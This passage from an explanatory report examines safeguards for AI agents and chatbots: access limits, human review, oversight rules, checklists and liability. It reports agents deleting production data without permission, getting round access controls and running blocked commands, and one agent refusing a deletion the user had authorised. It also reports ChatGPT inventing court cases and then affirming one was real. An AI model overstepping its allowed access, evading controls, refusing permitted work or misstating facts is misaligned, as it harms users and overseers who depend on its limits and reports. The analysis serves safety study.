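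Written rules also leave gaps. The rule that Crane's agent quoted afterwards banned destructive commands in Git, a tool that tracks changes to code, unless the user asked for them. It didn't cover deleting a volume, which is not a Git command, though a person would probably have understood that the rule's purpose covered databases too. Software that blocked only Git commands would have had the same gap, which is why least privilege works by listing what is allowed and refusing everything else.

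Warnings from ordinary software are not dependable either. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), an article by Prisma's developers promoting a new version, points out that when database tools block a dangerous command, the error message often names the option that overrides the block. An agent trying to finish its task then uses that option. Prisma responded by removing its command for wiping a database. But Madden concedes that no tool can stop an agent that has the database password, since it can connect directly.

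Yan, an independent researcher, studied how such limits fail by reconstructing 30 episodes from public complaints about three coding agents. In five of them, people had relied on a written instruction as if software enforced it. One user asked Google's Gemini CLI to delete only old notes and to show the list first, and it deleted thousands of current ones. In three others, a real control that the user had set up failed. For instance, Gemini CLI listed blocks on 14 commands as active, then ran one of those commands twice. In the largest group, 17 episodes, the controls worked as designed but covered less, or sometimes more, than the user could see.

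Yan chose well-documented cases and coded them alone, so these numbers don't show how common each failure is. They do suggest that people should test a limit before relying on it. A user who has blocked deletions can create a worthless file, ask the agent to delete it, and check whether it is still there. Written instructions remain useful for requests that access rules can't express, such as keeping a letter polite, and they take almost no effort to add.

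### How much damage agents cause

Nobody knows what share of agents' work ends in damage. The most useful collection of failures comes from Al Hasan and Biswas at Case Western Reserve University. They gathered 16,586 complaints and bug reports from the public GitHub pages of 13 AI coding systems and used three language models to narrow these to 789. People reviewed those 789 and confirmed 547 failures during ordinary work, with no attacker involved.

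| Finding among the 547 failures | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical in severity | 326 |
| Agent broke an explicit instruction | 221 |
| Data loss | 170 |
| Agent destroyed data, code or files without permission | 134 |
| Agent got round an access control | 100 |

One failure can appear in several rows. People file reports when something goes wrong, and nobody counted the sessions that went well, so the 134 destructive failures could be a large or a tiny share of use. The figures do show that these failures are more than a handful of viral stories. Agents got round access controls in 100 cases, and agents have also got past restrictions during testing, which is a reason not to rely on any single limit.

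For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories and the press. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records. Of these, 92 were failures with no attacker, and 87 of those caused real harm. Of the 92 failures, 44 involved physical machines that ran no generative AI, and only 38 involved a generative system that took the harmful action itself.

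Employees of a company that sells security products for agents compiled the registry. They disclose this conflict of interest and warn against reading their counts as failure rates. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources had no information on how any safeguard performed. Readers can therefore use the registry to find failures to test for, but not to estimate how much damage least privilege or backups prevent. Adding its totals to those of Al Hasan and Biswas would count some events twice, because both collections draw on public reports about coding agents.

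### When limits get in the way

People often object that an agent with little access does little useful work. Much of an agent's value comes from finishing a whole job unattended, and each restriction leaves part of the job to a person. Madden admits that many developers give agents their live database passwords because it is convenient, especially on small projects. Badly designed limits add to the temptation to give agents too much access. In one of Yan's cases, OpenAI's Codex refused to delete files even though the user had specifically authorised the deletion and turned on the "full access" setting. The only reason it gave was "blocked by policy", and it offered no way to approve the deletion.

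The objection holds for some kinds of access, but PocketOS's agent did not need the power to delete live volumes to do a job in the staging environment. Removing that power would have taken the company a few minutes, and the agent could still have done the job. An organisation can begin by removing access that no task uses, before making the harder choices about access that tasks do use.

When an agent needs live data, companies often let it read the data but not change it. Replit's agent now reads an app's live data through a read-only copy, which may lag slightly behind the original. Railway offers AI tools short-lived access to projects the customer selects, and can collect proposed changes so that someone reviews them together, which takes less time than answering an approval prompt for each one. Prisma plans a service that would try a change on a duplicate of the live database, make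 a backup and then apply the change itself, so that neither the developer nor the agent needs the database's password. All three companies are describing their own products, and none gives figures for how much the restrictions slow work down.

How much access to give an agent depends on how much damage a failure would do and who would bear it. Suppose full access saves a developer $50 of work a week, and rebuilding a deleted website would cost $2,000. Full access is worthwhile as long as the agent deletes the site less than once every 40 weeks. If a backup that the agent can't reach cuts the cost of recovery to $200, full access is worthwhile even with a deletion every five weeks. Someone with a personal website could reasonably accept that risk, but PocketOS could not, because its customers were running their businesses on the database. Backups and delayed deletion would have helped both,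 since they limit the damage without restricting the agent's work.

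## Having a person check the output

Limits on an agent's access don't prevent wrong answers. An agent with read-only access to a firm's records can still give a customer false information about a refund, so firms often have someone read each letter before it goes out. In the inequality for choosing tasks, this check lowers the share of errors that go uncaught.

How much a human check helps depends on what the reviewer sees, how long they have, what they can compare the output with, and whether they can refuse it. A clerk who sees only an AI-written refund letter can judge its tone and grammar. If the clerk can also see the order record, they can check whether the refund date is right, but they probably won't if the firm allows 20 seconds a letter. If a manager complains about every letter the clerk holds back, the clerk will soon stop doing it. A firm could truthfully say that any of these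 arrangements has a "human in the loop", the usual phrase for a person who must approve what a system does.

### Invented court citations

Language models sometimes hallucinate, producing false details that look real. In legal work, the most notorious hallucinations are citations of court decisions that do not exist. Human review ought to catch these easily, because anyone with access to a legal database can look up a citation in minutes. American lawyers must also make a reasonable inquiry into the law behind any court filing they sign.

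In the best-known case, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had limited access to federal cases through his firm's research service, so he asked ChatGPT for decisions that supported Mata, and it made some up. *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Castel's sanctions order of June 2023, describes what happened next.

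Schwartz searched for the full text of one decision, *Varghese*, and could not find it. He cited it in the brief anyway because he assumed that ChatGPT could not invent a case. Peter LoDuca, who signed the brief, read it for "flow" and large grammatical errors but looked up none of the cases, because he trusted Schwartz, his colleague of more than 25 years. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court they could not find most of the decisions, and LoDuca forwarded their reply to Schwartz without reading it. When the court demanded copies, the two men submitted extracts that ChatGPT had written. Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it answered that the case "does indeed exist", though he gave conflicting accounts of when he asked. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

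LoDuca did not check the brief against any outside source. Schwartz looked for one case in an outside source and could not find it, but he assumed that the decision was unpublished or hard to get. Avianca's lawyers caught the problem because they looked the cases up and stood to gain from finding a fault.

The software developer Simon Willison hoped in 2023 that the publicity would "inoculate" other lawyers against the same mistake. Willison (2025) called that assumption naive in *AI Hallucination Cases*, which discusses a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris. According to Charlotin's own *AI Hallucination Cases*, the database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, but not fake citations that no court has addressed.

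The database held 129 cases in about May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*. By December it held 712 and was growing by five or six a day, Ochsner reported for Bloomberg in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. The latest count, from 23 November 2026, is 2,334. But the number of new cases per quarter has started to fall. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. If he is right, lawyers' checking has improved less than one might infer from the figures. The counts for recent quarters may also rise a little as he finds more decisions.

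*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the cases involve people who represented themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 4 American entries involving a lawyer for 2023, 14 for 2024, 207 for 2025 and 361 for 2026 up to 12 October.

Charlotin himself doesn't think there are that many cases. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, from Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, reports about one documented hallucination for every 41,000 US cases filed since the start of 2023. That figure includes cases in which nobody used AI and leaves out fakes that nobody noticed, so it's a poor measure of how well lawyers check AI's work. The database shows that hundreds of lawyers let fakes through, though all of them were obliged to look their cases up. Looking up a citation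 works almost every time someone does it, and why professionals skip a duty they know well is a separate question.

Looking up a citation catches only cases that don't exist, though. Hicks, writing for the Free Law Project, which runs a free lookup service, points out that finding a case doesn't show that it supports the argument, so someone still has to read it. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that an American appeals court said in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa) describes a lawyer, the chair of his firm's AI subcommittee, who learned that quotations in his filing did not exist. The cases were real, so he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place.

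Scientific publishing has the same problem on a larger scale. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contain 146,932 invented references. Journals' review and publication processes caught only a fraction of the errors.

### Why attention fades

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discussed chemical plants and aircraft where a computer runs the process and a person watches for faults. She cited studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display attentively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor for faults, and someone then has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers often tried to keep operators attentive by making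 them fill in a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge's more serious irony is that a company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. If the company automated the decision because human judgement wasn't good enough, the operator has no good standard for checking the computer's decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Operators also lose skills they no longer use, so they are less able to take over when something goes wrong, which is when the work is hardest.

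A lawyer checking a draft brief is in a better position than Bainbridge's operator, because the lawyer has time to look things up. The half-hour limit applies most directly to people who watch an agent at work. But people who review finished drafts also lose skill, and a long run of correct output makes them less alert too. This drop in alertness is one source of automation bias, and it means that reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors as a system improves.

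Suppose a hypothetical firm uses a model that makes errors in 2% of its letters, and a reviewer catches 60% of those errors, so 0.8% of letters go out wrong. A better model makes errors in only 0.2% of letters, but the reviewer has grown used to good letters and catches only 20% of the errors, so 0.16% of letters go out wrong.

| Per 10,000 letters | Old model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Letters with an error | 200 | 20 |
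| Errors the reviewer catches | 120 | 4 |
| Errors that get through | 80 | 16 |
| Share of letters sent with an error | 0.8% | 0.16% |

Customers are much better off with the better model, even though the reviewer has become three times worse at catching errors. But the review now contributes very little, because without it 20 errors would get through instead of 16. At two minutes a letter, reading all 10,000 takes about 333 hours, so the firm now pays for 83 hours of reading per error caught, compared with less than three hours with the old model.

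The gain would disappear if each missed error did five times as much harm as before. That could happen, because the errors that a checker misses tend to look right. For example, a false account of a real court case is harder to spot than a case that does not exist.

### Experiments on people working with AI

The largest body of evidence compares people working with AI to people alone and AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which is the gap in average performance divided by the typical spread of individual results. A *g* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

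People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse, by 0.23, than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is close to what a reviewer does.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. Where people were more accurate, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues give examples from experiments that used the same design for different tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people can tell when to overrule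 the AI only if they are good at the task.

Combinations of people and AI showed an average loss of 0.27 in tasks where people chose between fixed options. In tasks where people created something, such as text or images, there was an average gain of 0.19, but this was based on only 34 results and could be due to chance. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference.

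These experiments mostly predate today's language models, but the pattern has held. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35, though only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed that second comparison. The combination did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. Human audits covered only 30 papers at each stage, so the agents may have misread some papers without anyone noticing.

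A hospital or court that cannot legally hand a decision to a machine should care most about how people using AI compare with people alone, and that comparison favours using AI. A reviewer who overrules a good model too often may lower its average accuracy and still be worth employing because they stop one disastrous mistake. The pooled averages can't show how often that happens.

### Doctors who see wrong advice

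Some researchers have tested human review directly by giving professionals advice that the researchers knew was wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

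| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Correct suggestions account for part of each gap, so the table overstates the harm from wrong ones. But wrong advice can also leave people worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations made them much less accurate than without AI. It adds that people defer more to AI output that is harder to verify.

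Training doctors to use AI does not remove the problem. In 2025 Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with about 85% for the doctors given advice without errors.

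A more encouraging randomised trial tested AMIE, Google's medical language model, with general cardiologists. According to *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (2026), the cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of AMIE's responses, such as a heart abnormality that the scan report did not mention. They usually caught these hallucinations, and their assessments had fewer errors overall with AMIE than without it. The true rate may be higher than 6.5%, which counts only the hallucinations they reported. However, the cardiologists could check AMIE's responses against the patient's test results, which many of the errors contradicted, while the radiologists in Dratsch's study had only the image and their own judgement of it.

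Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked on written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

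### Approving an agent's requests

Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of these requests. Security engineers speak of approval fatigue, which is automation bias made worse by repetition. After many harmless requests, people approve the next one without reading it.

A 93% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all requests. We could judge the check only if Anthropic reported what share of the harmful requests people refused. People also seem to grow tired of being asked. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that new users let the agent run without approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while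 it worked, so some of them had switched from approving each step to watching for trouble, which Bainbridge thought people could not keep up for long.

A reviewer can also lack the information to judge a request. Someone who saw PocketOS's agent ask to delete a volume identified only by a string of letters and digits would have had to find out which database it held before deciding. Access limits can reduce requests, since an agent confined to a test copy has less reason to ask. Anthropic found in 2025 that confining Claude Code to approved folders and network connections cut the permission prompts its own staff saw by 84%.

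### When rules require a human

Governments often respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring an official to oversee them. The legal and technology scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that they are ineffective and harmful. People mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies call for, because they follow an algorithm's bad advice and override its good advice. Yet the requirement reassures the public, so an agency can adopt a flawed system it might otherwise have had to abandon. When the system goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame the official who approved the decision.

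Green wanted to reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm to make a decision, an agency would have to show why an algorithm is suitable for it and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public and its elected representatives would then decide whether to accept the agency's case.

Defenders of oversight rules can argue that citizens are entitled to have a person hear their objections. This is a strong argument for letting people appeal to an official who has time to look at the facts and the power to change the outcome, which is different from having someone sign off on every decision. Defenders can also argue that weak review is better than none, but that is true only if the agency would have used the system anyway. If a city lets a risk score influence child welfare cases only because it was promised a human check, the families may end up with less protection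 than before.

### Why a second reviewer may add little

If one reviewer misses 40% of errors, it is tempting to add another and expect the two together to miss 40% of 40%, which is 16%. With the old model in the letters example, 0.32% of letters would then go out wrong instead of 0.8%. This multiplication is correct only if the two reviewers' mistakes are independent, meaning that the second is just as likely to catch an error that the first missed as any other. In general,

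share both miss = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses.

Two reviewers' mistakes are seldom independent, even if the reviewers never speak. Suppose half of all errors are obvious and every reviewer catches them, while the other half are subtle and each reviewer catches only 20% of them. Each reviewer then catches 60% of all errors. But the errors the first reviewer misses are all subtle, so the second misses 80% of those, and the pair miss 32% of all errors, twice the 16% expected if their mistakes were independent. A third reviewer would reduce that only to about 26%.

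Reviewers who know about each other may check less carefully, because each assumes the other is checking. LoDuca relied on Schwartz and Schwartz relied on ChatGPT, so having two lawyers gave their client, Mata, hardly more protection than having one. Schwartz also asked ChatGPT to confirm its own citation, which was not an independent check.

Another AI model can serve as the second reviewer, without a person's risk of boredom. AMIE would correct its own hallucination when a cardiologist asked about it, but by then the cardiologist already suspected the error. Vaccaro and colleagues had a model from a different family audit their automated analysis, and they warn that models from different families may still make similar errors. A second check is most useful when it uses different information. For a citation, that means searching a database of real court decisions, where the result does not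 depend on how convincing the brief sounds.

### What makes review work

Reviewers do best when they can compare the output with its source. Software can do the mechanical part of this work. For example, the Free Law Project's tool checks every citation in a brief against more than 18 million in its collection and flags those it cannot find, which leaves the lawyer more time to read the cases that matter most. Output from specialist research products also needs checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites tests in which such tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, though those rates come from a 2025 article and newer versions may do better.

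A firm can also have people check fewer letters more carefully. The 333 hours it spent glancing at 10,000 letters would allow 20 minutes on each of 1,000. It could choose 500 letters where a mistake would do the most harm, such as refusals of large claims, and pick the other 500 at random from the rest. The random sample will catch few errors, but it lets the firm estimate the error rate and see whether high-risk letters are being wrongly treated as harmless.

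The firm can test its reviewers by slipping some letters with known mistakes into the pile and counting how many they catch. If a reviewer catches 60% of the planted errors and also finds 30 real ones, there were probably about 50 real errors in the pile, and about 20 got through. The firm would otherwise have no record of these missed errors, but the estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. Airports test screeners the same way, by inserting images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that screeners see.

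Bainbridge warned against keeping operators alert by making the computer fail more often, because they would stop trusting it. A firm can avoid this by telling reviewers that it plants errors, revealing each one as soon as they have decided, and removing it before the letter goes out. The reviewers then learn what they tend to miss. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 results and found a similar benefit from feedback. Explanations of the AI's answers were associated with better joint performance when people also learned whether the answers were right, and with worse performance when they did not. The finding is tentative because few of the experiments gave feedback and the comparisons across studies were not randomised.

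## Why obvious checks are skipped, and what makes people do them

Anyone could have asked New York City's chatbot what the minimum wage was, or looked up the cases that ChatGPT gave Steven Schwartz. Those checks would have worked, but the people responsible skipped them. If that happens often, the prevention claim, that simple checks would have stopped such failures, can be true and still do little good.

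### Whether the check was obvious beforehand

People who know how events turned out tend to overestimate how predictable they were, which psychologists call hindsight bias. After the PocketOS deletion, it seems obvious that someone should have searched the company's files for powerful tokens, but the day before, a stray token was one of many possible problems at a small software firm.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested for hindsight bias in three experiments in a 1975 paper, which a medical journal later reprinted (Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*). In the first, students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the passage. Four other groups were also told how the war had ended, but each was given a different ending, so three of the four endings were false. All the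 students then estimated, from the passage, how likely each ending had been.

| Ending | Estimate by students told no ending | Estimate by students told this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true one) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurka victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of this experiment and made 24 such comparisons. In every one, students gave an ending a higher probability if they believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The ending they were told also changed which facts they thought were important. British officers had learned caution after early defeats, and students told that the British won gave this fact more weight than students told that the Gurkas won.

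Asking people to ignore what they knew hardly helped. In the second experiment, students learned the ending and then had to answer as if they hadn't. Their estimates for that ending were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who didn't know it. In the third, students guessed what others who didn't know the ending had answered, and the gap was 8.7 points.

Later attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online collection of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues found a clear effect among 890 people in 2021, but two more recent studies found none. Even in the original data, students who had read of a British victory put its probability at only 57%. Hindsight bias probably makes checks look somewhat more obvious than they were, but some of the failures that seem preventable probably were.

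Hindsight bias matters most for estimates of how many AI failures simple checks would have stopped. Raji and colleagues, like Al Hasan and Biswas, started from systems that had already failed, so anyone who uses their collections to judge what was preventable already knows the outcome. In a fairer test, reviewers would not know the outcome, as in Fischhoff's first group. They would read pre-launch descriptions of AI systems, only some of which later failed, and list the checks they would insist on. Only the failures those checks would have caught should count towards the claim that simple checks prevent failures, and the cost of the checks demanded for the harmless systems should count against it.

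For a single case, it is quicker to look for a warning given before the failure. Railway's documentation already said that backups were in the same volume as the data. Kevin Kim, a New York official, cited Air Canada's chatbot before reporters published the faults in the city's own chatbot. But hardly anyone would have guessed that a database command called "migrate diff" could empty a website's tables.

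### How warning signs become normal

People can also know about a warning for years and gradually stop treating it as a warning. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. The O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas from escaping between the segments of the booster rockets, had failed. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F. It was 36°F at lift-off. The company's managers, under pressure from NASA, had overruled the engineers.

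The sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to find managers who had knowingly broken the rules. After reading the records in the National Archives, she concluded that NASA had followed its own procedures. Engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights, worked out what they thought was the cause, and made repairs, and the shuttle kept returning safely. Reviewers judged new damage partly by what earlier reviewers had accepted, so the amount of damage they accepted grew a little at a time. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

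In *System Effects*, a later chapter comparing Challenger with the 2003 loss of the shuttle Columbia, Vaughan explains why the damage did not alarm people more. A flight with damage was often followed by one with little or none, which suggested that the repair had worked. Some incidents happened in such unusual circumstances that engineers did not expect them to recur. Others happened so often that they came to look normal. NASA stopped flights for faults that could plainly destroy the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct, but would not delay flights to investigate faults that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

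Senior officials knew about the O-ring damage, but they relied on analysis by the project teams that had already judged it acceptable. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy", because the organisation's structure concealed how serious the problem was even though nobody was hiding it. On the eve of the Challenger launch, the engineers who objected had too little data to persuade the managers that the cold made flying unsafe. The managers could instead have asked for evidence that flying was safe, which was also scarce.

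The shuttle's 24 flights without a disaster before Challenger were much weaker evidence of safety than they sound, because a vehicle that breaks up on average once in 20 flights has a 29% chance of getting through 24 of them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to give an AI system more important work as its record grows, and Vaughan's account shows how that can go wrong. An organisation that extends an AI system's work in this way needs to count near misses as well as disasters, and compare them with a limit it wrote down at the start.

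After Challenger, a presidential commission told NASA to set up a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over all safety staff. NASA created the office, but each space centre kept its own safety organisation, funded by the activities it was supposed to oversee. Insulating foam had been coming loose during launches for years, and NASA had come to accept that too. Seventeen years after Challenger, a piece of foam hit Columbia's wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return.

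### Fear of falling behind

NASA had to keep to its launch schedule partly to secure its yearly funding from Congress. Companies that use AI feel pressure mainly from competitors. In a survey of 2,000 chief executives by IBM (2025), 64% said the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value. Only 37% thought it better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow". So at least 27% of the executives had invested this way without thinking it better to be fast and wrong.

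The pressure can also come from the board. According to The Next Web's *Most CEOs think their boards are rushing AI*, 61% of the 351 chief executives in a Boston Consulting Group survey thought their boards were pushing AI too fast, though the survey couldn't show who was right. No one can test or restrict a system without knowing it is in use, but in another IBM survey, reported by CIO Dive, 70% of technology executives said teams were deploying AI faster than the IT department could track.

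Other surveys are less consistent. UC Today's *CEOs Bullish on AI But Fear They're Falling Behind, Cisco Research Finds* reports that 65% of chief executives worry about investing too little, up from 53% a year earlier. Fast Company Middle East describes a different survey in which 65% were more stressed about investing too much than about being left behind. The same person can have both worries. Cisco, IBM and Boston Consulting Group sell products or advice to companies adopting AI, so their figures show more reliably that the pressure is common than how strong it is.

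Competition also shortens the tests that developers run before release. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months but gave testers of its o3 model only days. People involved in the o3 testing said it was less thorough, though shorter testing is not always worse, since software can run many tests quickly. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some outside testers were getting days instead of weeks, often with a limit on how many requests they could send the model. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that companies give this access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". NASA's safety staff had a similar problem because they depended on the programmes they were checking.

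A company that wants to be careful may also fear that being careful alone will put it at a disadvantage. In February 2026 Anthropic removed a commitment to pause the training of more advanced models if their abilities outpaced its safety measures. According to Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic (2026) added that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that one company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards without help from others. It now publishes safety goals and grades its own progress towards them.

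*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied this pressure in a game where pairs of players chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but it also raised their risk of a setback if they won or tied the race. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

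Fernández Domingos and Han expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference. Players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. But players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and those who were behind chose it more than those who were ahead. These two findings are tentative because the researchers looked for them only after their planned tests had found no effect. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI developer can put other people at risk, which gives it less reason to hold back. If the findings are right, a rule that binds every competitor should work better than an appeal to each one's caution, because nobody falls behind by obeying it.

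### Checklists

Checklists are the cheapest remedy for forgotten precautions, and the best-known evidence for them comes from surgery. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. The team confirms the patient's identity and operation, asks about allergies, checks that antibiotics have been given on time, and counts the sponges and instruments.

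Haynes and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, tested a surgical checklist at eight hospitals in different cities, including Toronto, New Delhi, London and Ifakara in Tanzania. They compared 3,733 patients who had surgery before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 who had it afterwards. Ontario later pressed all its hospitals to adopt surgical checklists by making them publicly report how often they used one. Urbach and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared more than 100,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before adoption with a similar number in the three months after.

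| | Deaths before | Deaths after | Complications before | Complications after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals (Haynes and colleagues) | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Ontario (Urbach and colleagues) | 0.71% | 0.65% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The margin of error for the odds of death runs from a fall of about 20% to a rise of about 3%, so the checklist may have saved some lives there, but it did not come close to halving deaths.

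The eight hospitals used the same checklist as Ontario's but differed in other ways. They had chosen to take part, local leaders trained their staff, and researchers were watching. Some were in poor countries, where deaths were more common and teams had more basic steps to add. At the four sites in rich countries, deaths fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could be chance. Haynes and colleagues also had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, so other improvements may have contributed to the fall in deaths.

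Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in almost every operation, but in an editorial published with the Ontario study, the surgeon Lucian Leape argued that many teams had probably not really used it. A nurse can tick every box while the surgeon is washing their hands, and the hospital will report full compliance. Leape's explanation is plausible, but it would be too convenient to blame every disappointing result on improper use.

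An AI checklist can easily become a form that someone fills in afterwards. Many of the questions Coyne suggests to public bodies, such as how convincing a company's evidence is, have no answer that a colleague could quickly verify. These questions are useful for starting a discussion before a purchase, but for routine use, tasks that leave evidence are better.

| Question that someone can simply tick | Task that leaves evidence |
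|---|---|
| Do we have backups? | Restore last night's backup on another machine and record how long it took |
| Is the agent's access limited? | Use the agent's own password to try to delete a worthless file from the live system |
| Has anyone tested the system? | Run 100 of our own cases and keep the list of mistakes |
| Does a person review the output? | Plant ten errors and count how many the reviewer catches |

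PocketOS could truthfully have ticked the first question, since it had backups, but the first task would have shown how old its only independent copy was. Surgeons also go through the list while they can still stop, and a firm can do the same by withholding the agent's live password until someone has finished the tasks. That person needs the authority to say no, which a junior employee facing an impatient board may not have.

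### Reasonable care and the Hand formula

A firm may take more care if it has to pay for the harm it causes. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) describes how commercial incentives favour speed over safety, and presents liability as one of the few restraints. Many legal systems have a basic rule that people must take reasonable care not to harm others they could foreseeably affect. Anyone who breaks it is negligent and has to compensate the victims.

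The American judge Learned Hand put the idea into algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk, and the employee who should have been on board had been away for 21 hours. Hand reasoned that the owner should have kept someone there if the burden of doing so was less than the probability of an accident times the loss it would cause:

B < P × L

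When a precaution only reduces the risk, the right-hand side should be the loss it would prevent. Suppose a company's chatbot answers 50,000 questions about refunds a year and gets one in 500 wrong, and each wrong answer costs the customer $600. That is 100 wrong answers and $60,000 of harm a year. For $8,000 a year, an employee could test the bot every month on a set of standard questions and correct what it got wrong, which would prevent 70 of the errors. This would prevent $42,000 of harm, more than the test costs, so the company owes it to its customers.

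The company could also pay someone $2 an answer to read each one before customers see it. That would cost $100,000 and prevent at most $18,000 of harm from the 30 remaining errors, so reasonable care doesn't require it. If the bot gave advice on medicines and each error cost $20,000, those 30 errors would cause $600,000 of harm, and reasonable care would require the reading as well as the test.

This is close to the inequality for choosing tasks, except that the company has to count everyone's losses, not only its own. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, add that courts also consider how much a precaution would reduce the usefulness of the activity. A speed limit of five kilometres an hour would prevent many deaths but make cars nearly useless. They note that judges rarely do this calculation, because nobody can give precise values to the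 probabilities and losses. Courts mostly look at whether the effort someone made to reduce a risk was obviously out of proportion to it.

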